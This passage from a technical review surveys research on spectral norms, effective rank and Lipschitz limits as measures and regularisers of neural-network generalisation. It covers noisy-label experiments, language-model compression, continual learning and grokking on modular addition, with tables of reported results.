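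The margins, normalised as in their theorem, were also larger for easier data sets. They were far larger for handwritten digits than for CIFAR-10. The network made many test errors on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and its margins there were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels.

When Bartlett and colleagues added weight decay at several strengths, the normalised margins did not visibly improve, and generalisation hardly changed. They show this in a plot but give no numbers. If weight decay lowered the rank of these networks, as it did in the later study by Yunis and colleagues, the lower rank brought little benefit. But neither study measured both rank and margins.

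### Spectral norms as predictors of test error

A fairer test of a complexity measure is whether it can rank networks that all learned the same data with true labels. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, ran this test on more than 40 measures. They chose three values for each of seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay, optimiser and dropout, which switches off random units during training. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2,187 combinations. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, so that all the networks fitted the training data about equally well.

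They scored each measure by rank correlation. Each pair of networks counts as +1 if the network with the higher measured complexity has the larger generalisation gap, and −1 if it has the smaller one. The average over all pairs is 1 for a perfect measure and about 0 for one that does no better than chance. Because a measure could score well just by detecting one influential setting, they also calculated the correlation among networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings.

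| Measure | All pairs | Average over single settings | Depth only | Learning rate only | Weight decay only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of squared spectral norms | −0.56 | −0.48 | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.14 |
| The same product, adjusted for depth | 0.10 | −0.22 | 0.91 | −0.72 | −0.14 |
| Sum of squared Frobenius norm over squared spectral norm | −0.01 | 0.24 | −0.90 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Sharpness | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

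The correlation for the product of spectral norms had the wrong sign, at −0.56, which means that the product put about 78 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. Dividing by the margin did not help, nor did using the main terms of a spectral bound similar to the one by Bartlett and colleagues. The correlation was again −0.56 on a second data set, photographs of house numbers.

Depth accounts for part of this failure. Deeper networks generalised better here, but their norm products were larger because they included more layers. The adjusted version rescales the layers to equal norms and sums the squares, which changes the correlation for depth from −0.91 to 0.91. Counting parameters also gives −0.91. Both versions therefore only reflect which network is deeper, and they differ in whether they predict that it will generalise better or worse.

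The adjustment does not change the other six correlations, which are all negative. Dropout, for example, usually narrows the generalisation gap, but networks trained with more of it had larger norms. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the randomness of dropout at least partly causes this.

The third measure in the table is close to the sum of the layers' stable ranks. When only the learning rate or the weight decay changed, it correlated with generalisation much better than the spectral norms did, and lower stable rank went with better generalisation. Its overall correlation is near zero largely because the sum includes more layers in deeper networks.

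The measure that did best was sharpness, which is high if a small worst-case change to the weights, relative to their size, can raise the training error to 10 per cent. Sharpness depends on how the network responds to changes in its weights, not just on their norms.

These results are compatible with the measurements by Bartlett and colleagues, because that group changed the labels and the data sets, while Jiang and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed the training. Spectral norms can apparently distinguish memorising from learning, but they are a poor guide to which of two networks has learned better.

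### Later re-analyses

An average can hide cases in which a measure always fails, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked at the worst case in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They trained new networks on the same two data sets, with ten random seeds for each configuration, and compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect. They ignored differences in test error too small to distinguish from noise.

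Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 measures, and each predicted the wrong direction every time in at least one comparison. Spectral measures also did poorly on average. The study did not use dropout, so dropout cannot be the only reason spectral norms did poorly. It also found that noise was a serious problem for some comparisons. Of 4,000 comparisons between networks of different widths, only 328 had a large enough difference in test error to keep.

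Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many such measures are fragile: small changes to training alter them greatly but barely affect test error. Their main example is the path norm, which they calculate from the squares of all the weights. They trained a 50-layer image classifier on pictures of clothing. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm was about 100,000 for small training sets and fell steadily as they added data. With the optimiser Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. They report that measures of spectral distance were also unstable.

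One objection is that a measure should depend on the optimiser, because different optimisers can find different functions. Zhang and Louis reply that they are criticising large changes in the measure when test error and predictions stay almost the same.

They also prove that a scale-invariant network trained with a fixed learning rate and fixed weight decay computes the same function at every step as it does in a matched run with an exponentially increasing learning rate and changing weight decay. Norms can become arbitrarily large in the second run, but both runs have the same test error. This objection applies only to norms, because stable rank and effective rank do not depend on scale.

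### Heavy-tailed spectra

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a different sign of a good network in papers from 2020 and 2021. They found that, in many large trained networks, the large squared singular values of each weight matrix roughly follow a power law, with the number of values near λ falling off as λ^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large values. The share of values in the tail that are more than ten times as large as its smallest value is 0.1 per cent if α is 4 and 10 per cent if α is 2.

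In families of published image classifiers, networks with better test accuracy tended to have a lower average α, weighted towards layers with large spectral norms. Martin and Mahoney interpret the heavy tails as a sign of correlations the network has learned from its data. A randomly initialised matrix normally has no such tail.

Martin and Mahoney's view of heavy-tailed spectra conflicts with the simple rule that smaller singular values mean a better network. A heavy tail consists of singular values far above the typical one, which a spectral norm penalty or a cap reduces first. Their view also differs from a preference for low rank. A heavy-tailed matrix can have a low stable rank because a few directions dominate, but it also keeps many smaller nonzero singular values. They treat a collapse in rank as a symptom of too much regularisation.

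For the same α, a larger spectral norm makes their score worse, so they associate quality with the shape of the spectrum rather than its size. Yunis and colleagues saw the gap between the top singular values and the rest widen, which is compatible with both heavy tails and falling effective rank.

The evidence for heavy tails is also correlational. Networks in one published family often differ mainly in depth, and differences in depth made the spectral norm measures misleading in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues. A score that correlates with depth could rank such a family correctly without measuring what makes the deeper networks generalise better.

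### Rank and generalisation may share a cause

Jiang and colleagues describe two explanations for a correlation between a complexity measure and generalisation. Changing a training setting might lower the measure, which might then improve generalisation. Or the change might lower the measure and improve generalisation separately, in which case lowering the measure by other means would not help the network generalise.

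The researchers' own results are consistent with both explanations. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, the sum of approximate stable ranks had a correlation of 0.67 with the generalisation gap. Ranking the same networks by their weight decay coefficient alone gave a correlation of 0.74. Among networks that differed only in learning rate, the correlations were 0.74 for stable rank and 0.73 for the learning rate itself. Stable rank therefore predicted generalisation about as well as the setting that the researchers had changed.

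Dziugaite and colleagues give a simpler example in which the measure is certainly not the cause. A support vector machine chooses the shortest weight vector that separates two classes with a fixed margin. A theorem bounds the machine's error in terms of that vector's length, and the bound can be accurate. The length reflects how easily the data can be separated, but doubling the vector after training leaves every predicted label, and therefore the error, the same.

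Rank differs from length because lowering the rank of a trained matrix usually changes the function. Low rank could therefore be a cause of better generalisation, but the structure of the data could also produce both, as in the comparison of true and random labels. Experiments that penalise rank directly can help separate these possibilities. However, Jiang and colleagues warn that a penalty that brings no improvement is hard to interpret, because ordinary training may already regularise the network in the same way.

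## Training experiments with noisy labels, images and text

Penalising the nuclear norm makes networks memorise fewer wrong labels than weight decay does, at least when training length is fixed. Penalising the largest singular value has improved accuracy on new images by a few percentage points, but it does not by itself prevent memorising. In language models trained on web text, both kinds of penalty made predictions worse for the same amount of training, and the strictest limit nearly halved accuracy. Because the researchers chose the penalty themselves, these results are better evidence of cause than measurements of existing networks are.

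### Why random labels test effective capacity

If someone assigns labels to pictures at random, a network can fit the labels only by memorising them, because nothing in a picture helps to predict its label. The share of random labels that a network fits under a given training procedure is a direct measure of its effective capacity. Accuracy on true labels doesn't measure this directly, because it can also come from a learned pattern. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made this test well known by training the same networks on true and on random labels. The random labels left several features of training largely unchanged, which surprised the researchers.

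The test also estimates the Rademacher complexity that appears in some generalisation bounds. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, used this link to measure how much a network memorises while it learns a real task. They gave every training example an extra random label and added a second output trained to predict it. Penalising the network when this output predicted well reduced memorising. This improved generalisation for some data sets and training set-ups but harmed it for others, so lower capacity does not always help.

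How much a network memorises also depends on its data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) found that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they fit noise. They also found that well-tuned regularisation, such as dropout, can make noise harder to fit without hurting generalisation on real data, which is what a useful penalty should do. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) points out that regularities in the images can still affect training when the labels are random.

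In many experiments, researchers train a network on data in which some labels are random and the rest are correct, then test it on new, correctly labelled examples. A network that learns the pattern without memorising the wrong labels does well on this test, while one that memorises them tends to repeat them on similar new examples.

### A nuclear norm penalty against wrong labels

Networks trained on random labels end up with higher-rank inner layers than networks trained on true labels, so there was already reason to expect a low-rank penalty to help. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports this difference in rank for a recurrent network.

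In October 2026, Andriianov and colleagues tested the idea by replacing 10, 25, 40 or 60 per cent of training labels at random. They compared their nuclear norm penalty, which they call spectral weight decay, with ordinary weight decay on the same matrices.

Their image task used only 3,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They trained a fully connected network with 15 million parameters and a recurrent network that reads each image row by row, both for 60 passes through the data. For text, they trained the last four blocks of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, for 25 passes on four classification tasks. Here both penalties acted on the change from the pretrained weights, so a strong penalty pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero.

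The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on correctly labelled test examples after training with 60 per cent random labels. Each figure is an average over five random choices of the wrong labels.

| Task | No penalty | Weight decay | Nuclear norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 45.7 | 45.8 | 63.6 |
| MNIST, recurrent network | 51.7 | 51.2 | 65.6 |
| News topics (AG News) | 44.1 | 78.4 | 81.1 |
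| Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia-14) | 73.7 | 96.7 | 97.9 |
| Question topics (Yahoo Answers) | 41.0 | 61.3 | 65.9 |
| Review ratings (Yelp) | 29.8 | 38.6 | 42.8 |

The largest gain over weight decay was 17.8 points on MNIST and 4.6 points on text. On MNIST, weight decay was hardly better than no penalty. A network that memorised every label and gave each new digit the label of a similar training digit would be right about 40 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on whether a random replacement label could happen to be correct. The fully connected network's scores of 45.7 and 45.8 per cent are near the top of this range.

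On text, most of the benefit came from having any penalty. On Yahoo Answers, weight decay towards the pretrained weights added 20.4 points, and switching to the nuclear norm added another 4.6.

The advantage also shrank when fewer labels were wrong. For the fully connected network, it was 7.9 points at 40 per cent noise and 3.3 at 25 per cent. At 10 per cent, the results had exactly the same mean and spread with the nuclear norm penalty as without it, so tuning had probably set the penalty's strength at or near zero.

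### What the fixed training length leaves open

Andriianov and colleagues always tested the network at the end of training, reasoning that people with noisy labels often have no correctly labelled examples for deciding when to stop. But they used correctly labelled examples to choose the strength of each penalty. Anyone with such examples could also stop ordinary training before the network memorises the errors, and the study did not compare the penalty with this simpler remedy.

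An experiment with a fixed training length also cannot show whether a penalty prevents memorising or only slows it down. If the penalised network would have fitted the wrong labels after 600 passes instead of 60, the penalty would not have changed its effective capacity under longer training.

The researchers attribute the gains to lower effective rank. That is plausible, but their penalty also shrinks every norm of the weights, and they did not vary rank and size separately. The five repetitions differed only in which labels were wrong, so the reported spread leaves out the variation that usually comes from different initial weights.

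### Limiting spectral norm and stable rank

*Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (Sanyal, Torr and Dokania, 2019) came closer to separating size from rank. Its method first applies spectral normalisation, which sets the largest singular value to 1. It then shrinks all the other singular values by a common factor until the stable rank falls to a chosen target. For singular values of 4, 2, 0.5 and 0.1, spectral normalisation gives 1, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.025. Shrinking these to a target stable rank of 1.1 gives 1, 0.31, 0.08 and 0.02. Both results have the same spectral norm and differ only in how quickly the singular values fall off.

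They trained several image classifiers on CIFAR-100 with random labels, for twice as many passes as with true labels. The networks with limited stable rank fitted fewer of the random labels than those with spectral normalisation alone. With true labels, limiting stable rank gave the highest training accuracy, so it did not make all learning harder. It also improved test accuracy. A 110-layer network scored 73.2 per cent, against 71.5 with spectral normalisation alone and 72.4 with neither.

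In this comparison, lowering the stable rank reduced memorisation even though the spectral norm was the same. This is the most direct evidence here that the shape of the spectrum affects effective capacity. However, the training length was again fixed, and Sanyal and colleagues note that stopping early itself greatly reduces memorisation of random labels.

Neural networks can still memorise training labels when only their spectral norm is limited. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) built networks whose Lipschitz constant cannot exceed 1, using weight matrices with all singular values equal to 1. One of these networks fitted random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96 per cent accuracy. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) also used Lipschitz-limited networks and reports 100 per cent training accuracy on random labels for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

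Dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1 that assigns the same labels. Limiting the constant to 1 therefore doesn't rule out any set of labels, as long as identical examples have the same label.

The limit does change which labels are worth fitting, and how much depends on the loss. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the usual loss on an example is

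log(1 + e^(−τ y f(x))),

where y is the label, f(x) the score and τ a number called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose two pictures are a distance of 1 apart and have opposite labels. Under a Lipschitz limit of 1, their scores can differ by at most 1, so the best balanced choice is 0.5 and −0.5. With τ = 1, this lowers the loss on each picture only from 0.69 to 0.47. With τ = 256, the loss becomes practically zero, so training has far more to gain from separating the pair.

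Multiplying τ by ten has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant ten times larger. When Béthune and colleagues varied τ on CIFAR-10, low values gave a small gap between training and test accuracy, but both levelled off at a modest value. With high values, the networks fitted the training data better but needed more examples to close the gap. A spectral norm limit therefore restrains memorisation only when the loss also rewards large margins.

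### Lower rank in language models

Andriianov and colleagues also trained language models from scratch with their nuclear norm penalty. The models had 124, 257 or 500 million parameters, followed the design of Meta's LLaMA models and were trained on 2.5 to 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. In the 257-million-parameter model, a penalty strength of 0.7 reduced the average effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the loss on held-out text by 1.10 per cent, compared with no penalty.

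Here the penalty made the model easier to compress but did not make it generalise better. An m×n matrix has mn entries, but if its rank is r, it can be stored as two factors with r(m + n) entries in total. A 1,280×1,280 matrix has about 1.64 million entries, while two factors of rank 400 have 1.02 million. Factoring a matrix of this size saves space only if its rank is below 640.

The researchers reduced each matrix to about its effective rank and measured how far they could compress a model without exceeding a given loss. When they allowed a loss up to 4 per cent above that of the best uncompressed model of the same size, the 500-million-parameter model shrank by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 under ordinary weight decay.

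The compressed model also ran 1.18 times as fast, compared with 1.01 times with weight decay. This speed-up appeared only when the processor handled many texts at once, because two small multiplications have more overhead than one large one. The input embeddings and the output layer were left uncompressed because the penalty barely lowered their rank and truncating them sharply damaged the model.

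Compression itself did little harm to a penalised model with 124 million parameters. Shrinking it by a factor of 1.42 raised its loss from 3.113 to 3.133 and changed its accuracy on three tests of science questions and everyday reasoning by less than half a percentage point.

The penalty worked much less well when the researchers added it after ordinary training. They took a 124-million-parameter model trained with weight decay and fine-tuned it on 32.8 million tokens, about 1.3 per cent of the original amount. The effective rank hardly changed until they used far larger penalties, with strengths of up to 250 instead of 7. At the same rank, the fine-tuned models had substantially higher loss than models penalised from the start.

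In another fine-tuning run, 1,000 steps lowered the effective rank by 15.9 per cent and raised the loss by 2.46 per cent. Prehab, an existing method for preparing trained models for compression, reduced the rank less at a similar loss. The researchers still considered the increase in loss too large to be practical. It may have occurred because the existing model already used many directions, and a short run gave it little time to move what it had learned into fewer of them.

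The results also depended on the optimiser. As the rank fell, the loss rose moderately with Adam and Lion but steeply with Muon. This fits with Muon's tendency to strengthen all singular directions equally, which works against a penalty that removes the weak ones.

### Penalising the largest singular value on images

In 2017, Yoshida and Miyato compared their spectral norm penalty with weight decay in image classification. They trained three types of network on three sets of photographs, using batches of either 64 or 4,096 examples per training step. Large batches make it easier to divide the work among many processors but usually lower test accuracy. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

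| Network and data | Batch 64: weight decay | Batch 64: spectral norm penalty | Batch 4,096: weight decay | Batch 4,096: spectral norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 67.2 | 66.9 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 71.8 | 70.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

With large batches, the spectral norm penalty performed best in all four cases, by 0.8 to 2.6 points. With small batches, each method performed best twice. Yoshida and Miyato used a single strength for each penalty in all eight settings, so some of the differences might disappear if the strengths were tuned for each setting. They also don't report how much the results vary between runs.

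The spectra differed as expected from the update rules. Without a penalty, a few singular values were much larger than the rest. Weight decay shrank the spectrum but kept this skewed shape, while the spectral norm penalty flattened it. The spectral norm penalty improved accuracy here but had the opposite effect on the spectrum from the nuclear norm penalty, so these gains cannot come from lower rank.

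Yoshida and Miyato attribute the gains from spectral regularisation to smoothness. They measured how steeply the loss changed with small changes to an input. During training, this slope rose on test images as the generalisation gap grew, but fell on training images. They concluded that a method should limit the slope everywhere, including at inputs outside the training set, as limiting the weight matrices does.

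The networks trained with the spectral norm penalty had flat spectra and generalised best in the case the paper examined, but small changes to their weights could raise the loss most steeply. This seems to conflict with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that sharpness predicts poor generalisation. However, they measured sharpness using changes relative to the size of the weights, and the penalised networks had smaller weights.

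Later experiments found larger gains when training data were scarce. Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, trained two networks on only 1,000 images from CIFAR-10. Besides the spectral norm penalty and capping, they tested a gradient penalty, which directly penalises the slope of the network's output at actual images. In the columns marked "augmented", training also used shifted and mirrored copies of the images. The figures are again test accuracy in per cent.

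| Method | VGG-11, augmented | VGG-11 | ResNet-18, augmented | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 51.3 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Spectral norm penalty | 54.6 | 45.1 | 47.0 | 39.6 |
| Capping | 54.1 | 46.7 | 47.1 | 37.3 |
| Gradient penalty | 54.8 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 45.0 |

Both spectral methods beat weight decay in every column, though by only 0.2 points in one of them. For ResNet-18 without augmentation, the gradient penalty was more than five points better than either spectral method. This is probably because the product of spectral norms can be far larger than the true slope, so lowering the product restricts the network in ways that aren't needed for smoothness.

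On 300 handwritten digits, capping raised accuracy from 89.3 to 90.7 per cent, while a penalty on the network's response to worst-case changes reached 94.2. Capping helped more on protein data, where the task was to decide whether a protein belongs to a given family after training on about 100 examples. It raised the average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.43 with weight decay to 0.58. Combining it with the worst-case penalty gave 0.63.

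Bietti and colleagues chose the settings behind the CIFAR-10 figures using 10,000 extra labelled images, ten times the size of the training set, which someone short of data would not have. The loss hardly fell when they applied a tight cap from the start, so they began with a loose cap and tightened it over the first few passes.

### Transformers with a limited Lipschitz constant

Newhouse and colleagues tried to enforce a Lipschitz bound on transformers throughout training. Ordinary attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so they first changed the architecture by removing the normalisation layers, scaling down the attention scores and replacing each residual sum with a weighted average of the block's input and output.

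A small transformer, with about two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, learned to predict Shakespeare's text with a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline's developer may not have tuned it carefully.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text and measured accuracy as the share of tokens predicted correctly. The limit in the table applies to every weight matrix and equals the spectral norm for square ones. The last column gives the largest number that appeared inside the network on a batch of 393,000 tokens.

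| Method | Limit per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Exact-style capping | 8 | 10^105 | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft capping | 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |
| Unconstrained baseline | None | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 had little more than half the baseline's accuracy. Matching the baseline took a bound of 10^264 and four times as much training text.

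These results could mean that predicting text well requires a function that changes sharply, or that the bound is too loose to be very informative about the function. Looseness certainly accounts for most of the 10^264 figure. Newhouse and colleagues calculate it by first working out, layer by layer, the largest activations that the weight limits would allow. The bound for each attention layer depends on these worst-case activations, so every overestimate makes later ones larger.

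The real activations never exceeded 160 on the test batch. If every entry of two outputs lies between −160 and 160, the outputs differ by at most 320 in any entry. Even if the two inputs were only 0.001 apart, the ratio of output change to input change would be at most 320,000, far below 10^264.

Small activations do not prove that a function is smooth, since even a function as steep as sin(1000x) stays between −1 and 1. The test batch also contains only ordinary text, whereas a Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. Design partly explains the contrast with the baseline's largest activation of 148,480, since another unconstrained baseline reached 37.4 per cent accuracy with a largest activation of only 1,464.

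The strictly limited model has low accuracy because every matrix is limited to 1, but smooth functions in general may not have to be so inaccurate. The limit also excludes networks whose matrices stretch some directions and later shrink them again, even if the complete function is smooth. A bound of 10 is not meaningful on its own. Dividing all the scores of the 10^264 model by 10^263 would, in exact arithmetic, give a bound of 10 and leave its accuracy at 39.5 per cent, but its probabilities would become almost equal for all tokens and useless for generating text. To find how smoothness itself affects accuracy, researchers would have to measure how strongly the trained models respond to small changes in their inputs and compare models on that basis.

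The one clear benefit of the limits was stable training. Without its normalisation layers, the modified transformer failed to train at all unless its weights were constrained. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the small activations might also allow number formats with fewer digits.

### Resistance to deliberate changes

A lower Lipschitz bound should make a classifier harder to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Newhouse and colleagues tested this on two fully connected networks that each classified about 45 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. They trained one with Muon and soft capping, which gave a bound of 15.2, and the other with AdamW and weight decay, which gave a bound of 7,618.8.

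They then searched for harmful changes of increasing size to 2,000 test images. The network with the lower bound kept a higher accuracy as the changes grew. The probability it gave the correct class started lower than the other network's but fell slowly, while the other network's fell sharply.

Matching the two networks' accuracy makes the comparison fairer, because a difference in accuracy could itself affect how robust each network looks. But the networks were also trained with different optimisers, and 45 per cent accuracy is low for CIFAR-10. Bietti and colleagues used a convolutional network with higher accuracy and found that spectral limits alone did not produce robust models. Combining the limits with training on deliberately altered images improved robustness. They suggest that this combination better controls the network's behaviour near real images, where a limit on the matrices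 may be too loose to help.

### Keeping a network trainable

In continual learning, a network trains on a sequence of tasks, starting each with the weights left by the last. Over time many networks become harder to train, a problem called loss of plasticity. Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, use a spectral penalty to prevent this. Their aim is to keep the network able to learn, not to make its function simple.

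A two-layer example shows how learning one task can hinder learning the next. Suppose the network learns to output 0 for the input (1, 0), and training leaves it with first-layer weights diag(1, 0.01) and second-layer weights (0, 0.01). The next task is to output 1 for the input (0, 1). The network outputs 0.0001, so the error is almost 1. But no entry of the gradients is larger than about 0.01, because each is the error multiplied by either 0 or 0.01. The network can represent the new answer, but it learns it very slowly.

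In larger networks, the researchers saw the largest singular values grow over many tasks while the smallest stayed about the same. They argue that the gradients from different examples then point in increasingly similar directions, which leaves training fewer ways to improve the network. Their penalty on each weight matrix is

(σ₁² − 1)²,

where σ₁ is the largest singular value. It pulls σ₁ towards 1, whereas Yoshida and Miyato's penalty pulls it towards 0 and could eventually shrink a layer too far. A similar term pulls the constants added in each layer towards zero.

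In one of their tests, an 18-layer image network had to memorise a set of random labels, then a completely new set, and so on. Without regularisation, the network gradually lost the ability to do this as its spectral norms rose, but with the spectral penalty it kept memorising new sets. Yoshida and Miyato introduced this kind of penalty to improve generalisation. Here it preserved effective capacity, which the unpenalised network lost because it had become too hard to train.

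The penalty also helped with tasks that have a real pattern. Lewandowski and colleagues rearranged the pixels of all images in a new way for each task, swapped labels between classes, or added five new classes at a time. Across these changes, the penalty was consistently among the best methods for test accuracy on tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. Its results depended less on the chosen strength than other regularisers' results did, which is useful when the later tasks are unknown.

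Reinforcement learning poses a similar problem, because a system that learns by trial and error changes its own training data as it improves. On simulated movement tasks with 16 training updates per action, the spectral penalty clearly beat a baseline with only normalisation layers. It matched the final performance of the strongest alternative, which repeatedly resets the whole network, and needed substantially less experience in five of the seven tasks.

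## Training experiments on modular arithmetic

Penalising the nuclear norm can make a network grok modular addition, but ordinary weight decay can too. In a preliminary comparison, the nuclear norm penalty was much faster, though the comparison may have used too little weight decay. Muon also speeds up grokking, as does a penalty on the size of a network's internal responses, and neither seems to work by lowering rank.

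### Two ways to fit the training pairs

Modular addition suits these experiments because researchers know what both memorising and following the rule look like inside a network. A network that memorises stores an answer for each training pair, like a lookup table, and has no useful answer for other pairs. During memorisation, the weights look like salt-and-pepper noise, according to *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026).

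The rule has a compact form made of waves. For inputs a and b, a network can give each possible answer c the score

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/97),

where the sum runs over a few whole-number frequencies k. For 60 and 50, the correct answer 13 makes a + b − c equal to 97, so every cosine is 1. Any other answer gives smaller cosines. A single frequency would already rank the answers correctly, but with k = 1 the runner-up would score 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the gap.

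The network can calculate these scores from the sine and cosine of each input, because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Each frequency needs two directions, one for the sine and one for the cosine, so five frequencies need about ten, and the networks in these experiments usually have at least 128. A preference for low rank should therefore favour the rule over the table, which makes the task an unusually easy test for low-rank penalties.

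Trained networks do find such solutions. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) examined the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input numbers, in three networks that had grokked. In the transformer, five frequencies accounted for 98.5 per cent of the embeddings' squared size. In the two fully connected networks, the top five accounted for about 75 per cent.

### A problem that weight decay cannot solve

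Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, started with matrix completion. They hid 30 of the 100 entries in a 10×10 matrix of rank 2 and trained a second matrix to match the other 70. With a small nuclear norm penalty, the error on the visible entries soon became tiny. The error on the whole matrix stayed high for much longer and then fell to the same level, which is the pattern of grokking.

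Weight decay alone never recovers the matrix. The loss does not depend on the hidden entries, so weight decay shrinks them all to zero. The nuclear norm depends on all the entries together, so reducing it moves the hidden entries towards values that fit the pattern of the visible ones.

If training starts from large random weights, the error can still drop suddenly under weight decay, because shrinking the weights toward zero brings them closer to the true entries. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding". Their negative result applies to a matrix that training adjusts directly, not to a product of two matrices, where weight decay acts like a nuclear norm penalty.

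They also proved how long the delay lasts. At first the gradient of the loss is much larger than the penalty, and the matrix moves to a nearby solution that fits the visible entries. Once that gradient has nearly vanished, the penalty reduces the surplus singular values by about ηλ per step, starting with the smallest. In the experiment η was 0.1 and λ was 0.0001, so a surplus singular value of 0.5 would take about 50,000 steps to disappear.

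The delay is therefore proportional to 1/(ηλ). Halving the penalty doubles the delay but also roughly halves the final error. If the penalty is too large, the matrix never fits the visible entries.

Notsawo and colleagues then trained a two-layer network on 40 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 97. They tried the nuclear norm penalty, weight decay, and a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values. All three led to grokking, including weight decay, which had not been enough in matrix completion. In each case, a smaller ηλ meant a longer delay. With the absolute-value penalty, the Frobenius norm of the weights rose even as the network generalised, so grokking does not require this norm to fall.

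### Why weak weight decay means a long delay

The same 1/(ηλ) delay can occur in models where rank plays no part. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that grokking can occur in linear regression, which only adjusts one list of weights on fixed features. They also proved that weak enough weight decay makes the delay arbitrarily long.

In the simplest case, the correct output is zero for every input. The model starts with random weights and has more weights than training examples. Gradient descent quickly removes the error in the directions that the training examples cover. In all other directions, only weight decay changes the weights, multiplying them by 1 − ηλ at each step. If ηλ is 0.00001, these weights take about 69,000 steps to halve. The model's outputs on new examples also depend on these directions, so the test error stays high long after the training error has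 gone.

Neural networks also change their features during the delay. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues developed a theory of this in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*. "Spectral" here refers to the eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how strongly small changes to the weights alter the network's outputs. Each eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the training examples, and its eigenvalue Λ measures how easily training can change the outputs in that pattern.

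With weight decay and a squared-error loss, a network never quite reaches its targets. In a network with one hidden layer, the fraction of each pattern that remains unlearned after the initial fit is

2λ/(Λ + 2λ).

If λ is 0.01, this is 2 per cent for a pattern with Λ = 1 but 67 per cent for one with Λ = 0.01. (This assumes a suitably scaled loss.) The remaining error keeps changing the network after it has fitted the training labels, and can slowly strengthen the wave patterns that make up the rule. In their simplified model, the strength of one such pattern follows

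dΛ/dt = 2λ(ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ),

where y is the size of the pattern in the correct answers and a measures how strongly the remaining error raises Λ. The factor 2λ at the front makes growth slow when weight decay is weak. Growth stops at

Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay),

which gets smaller as λ increases. Suppose that ay = 1 and that the network generalises once Λ reaches 0.5. With λ = 0.01, Λ heads for 0.99 and eventually passes 0.5. With λ above 0.75, it stops short of 0.5 and the network never generalises. Still stronger decay prevents the network from fitting even the training pairs. The model follows only one pattern and assumes that a is positive and constant.

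To test these predictions, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 fully connected networks on addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. After 24,000 steps, networks with weak decay had only memorised the training data, those with moderate decay had grokked, and those with strong decay had neither fit the training data nor generalised. Very high learning rates made training unstable.

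In the networks that grokked, test accuracy first reached 10 per cent after a time proportional to 1/(ηλ). The theory also matched the shapes of the boundaries between these regions, though the researchers had to fit the boundaries' positions to the runs. A grid of 1,890 transformers showed similar regions and the same scaling, even though transformers violate one of the theory's assumptions.

Manir and Rupa trained networks on 20 per cent of the pairs in addition modulo 97, varying the weight decay. The table shows their results for a four-layer fully connected network, with three random seeds per setting and up to 400,000 steps. The delay starts when the network fits the training pairs, and the last column gives the delay multiplied by the weight decay coefficient.

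| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Average delay in steps | Delay × weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19.4 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22.0 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 22.7 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25.3 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3, training pairs not fitted | – | – |

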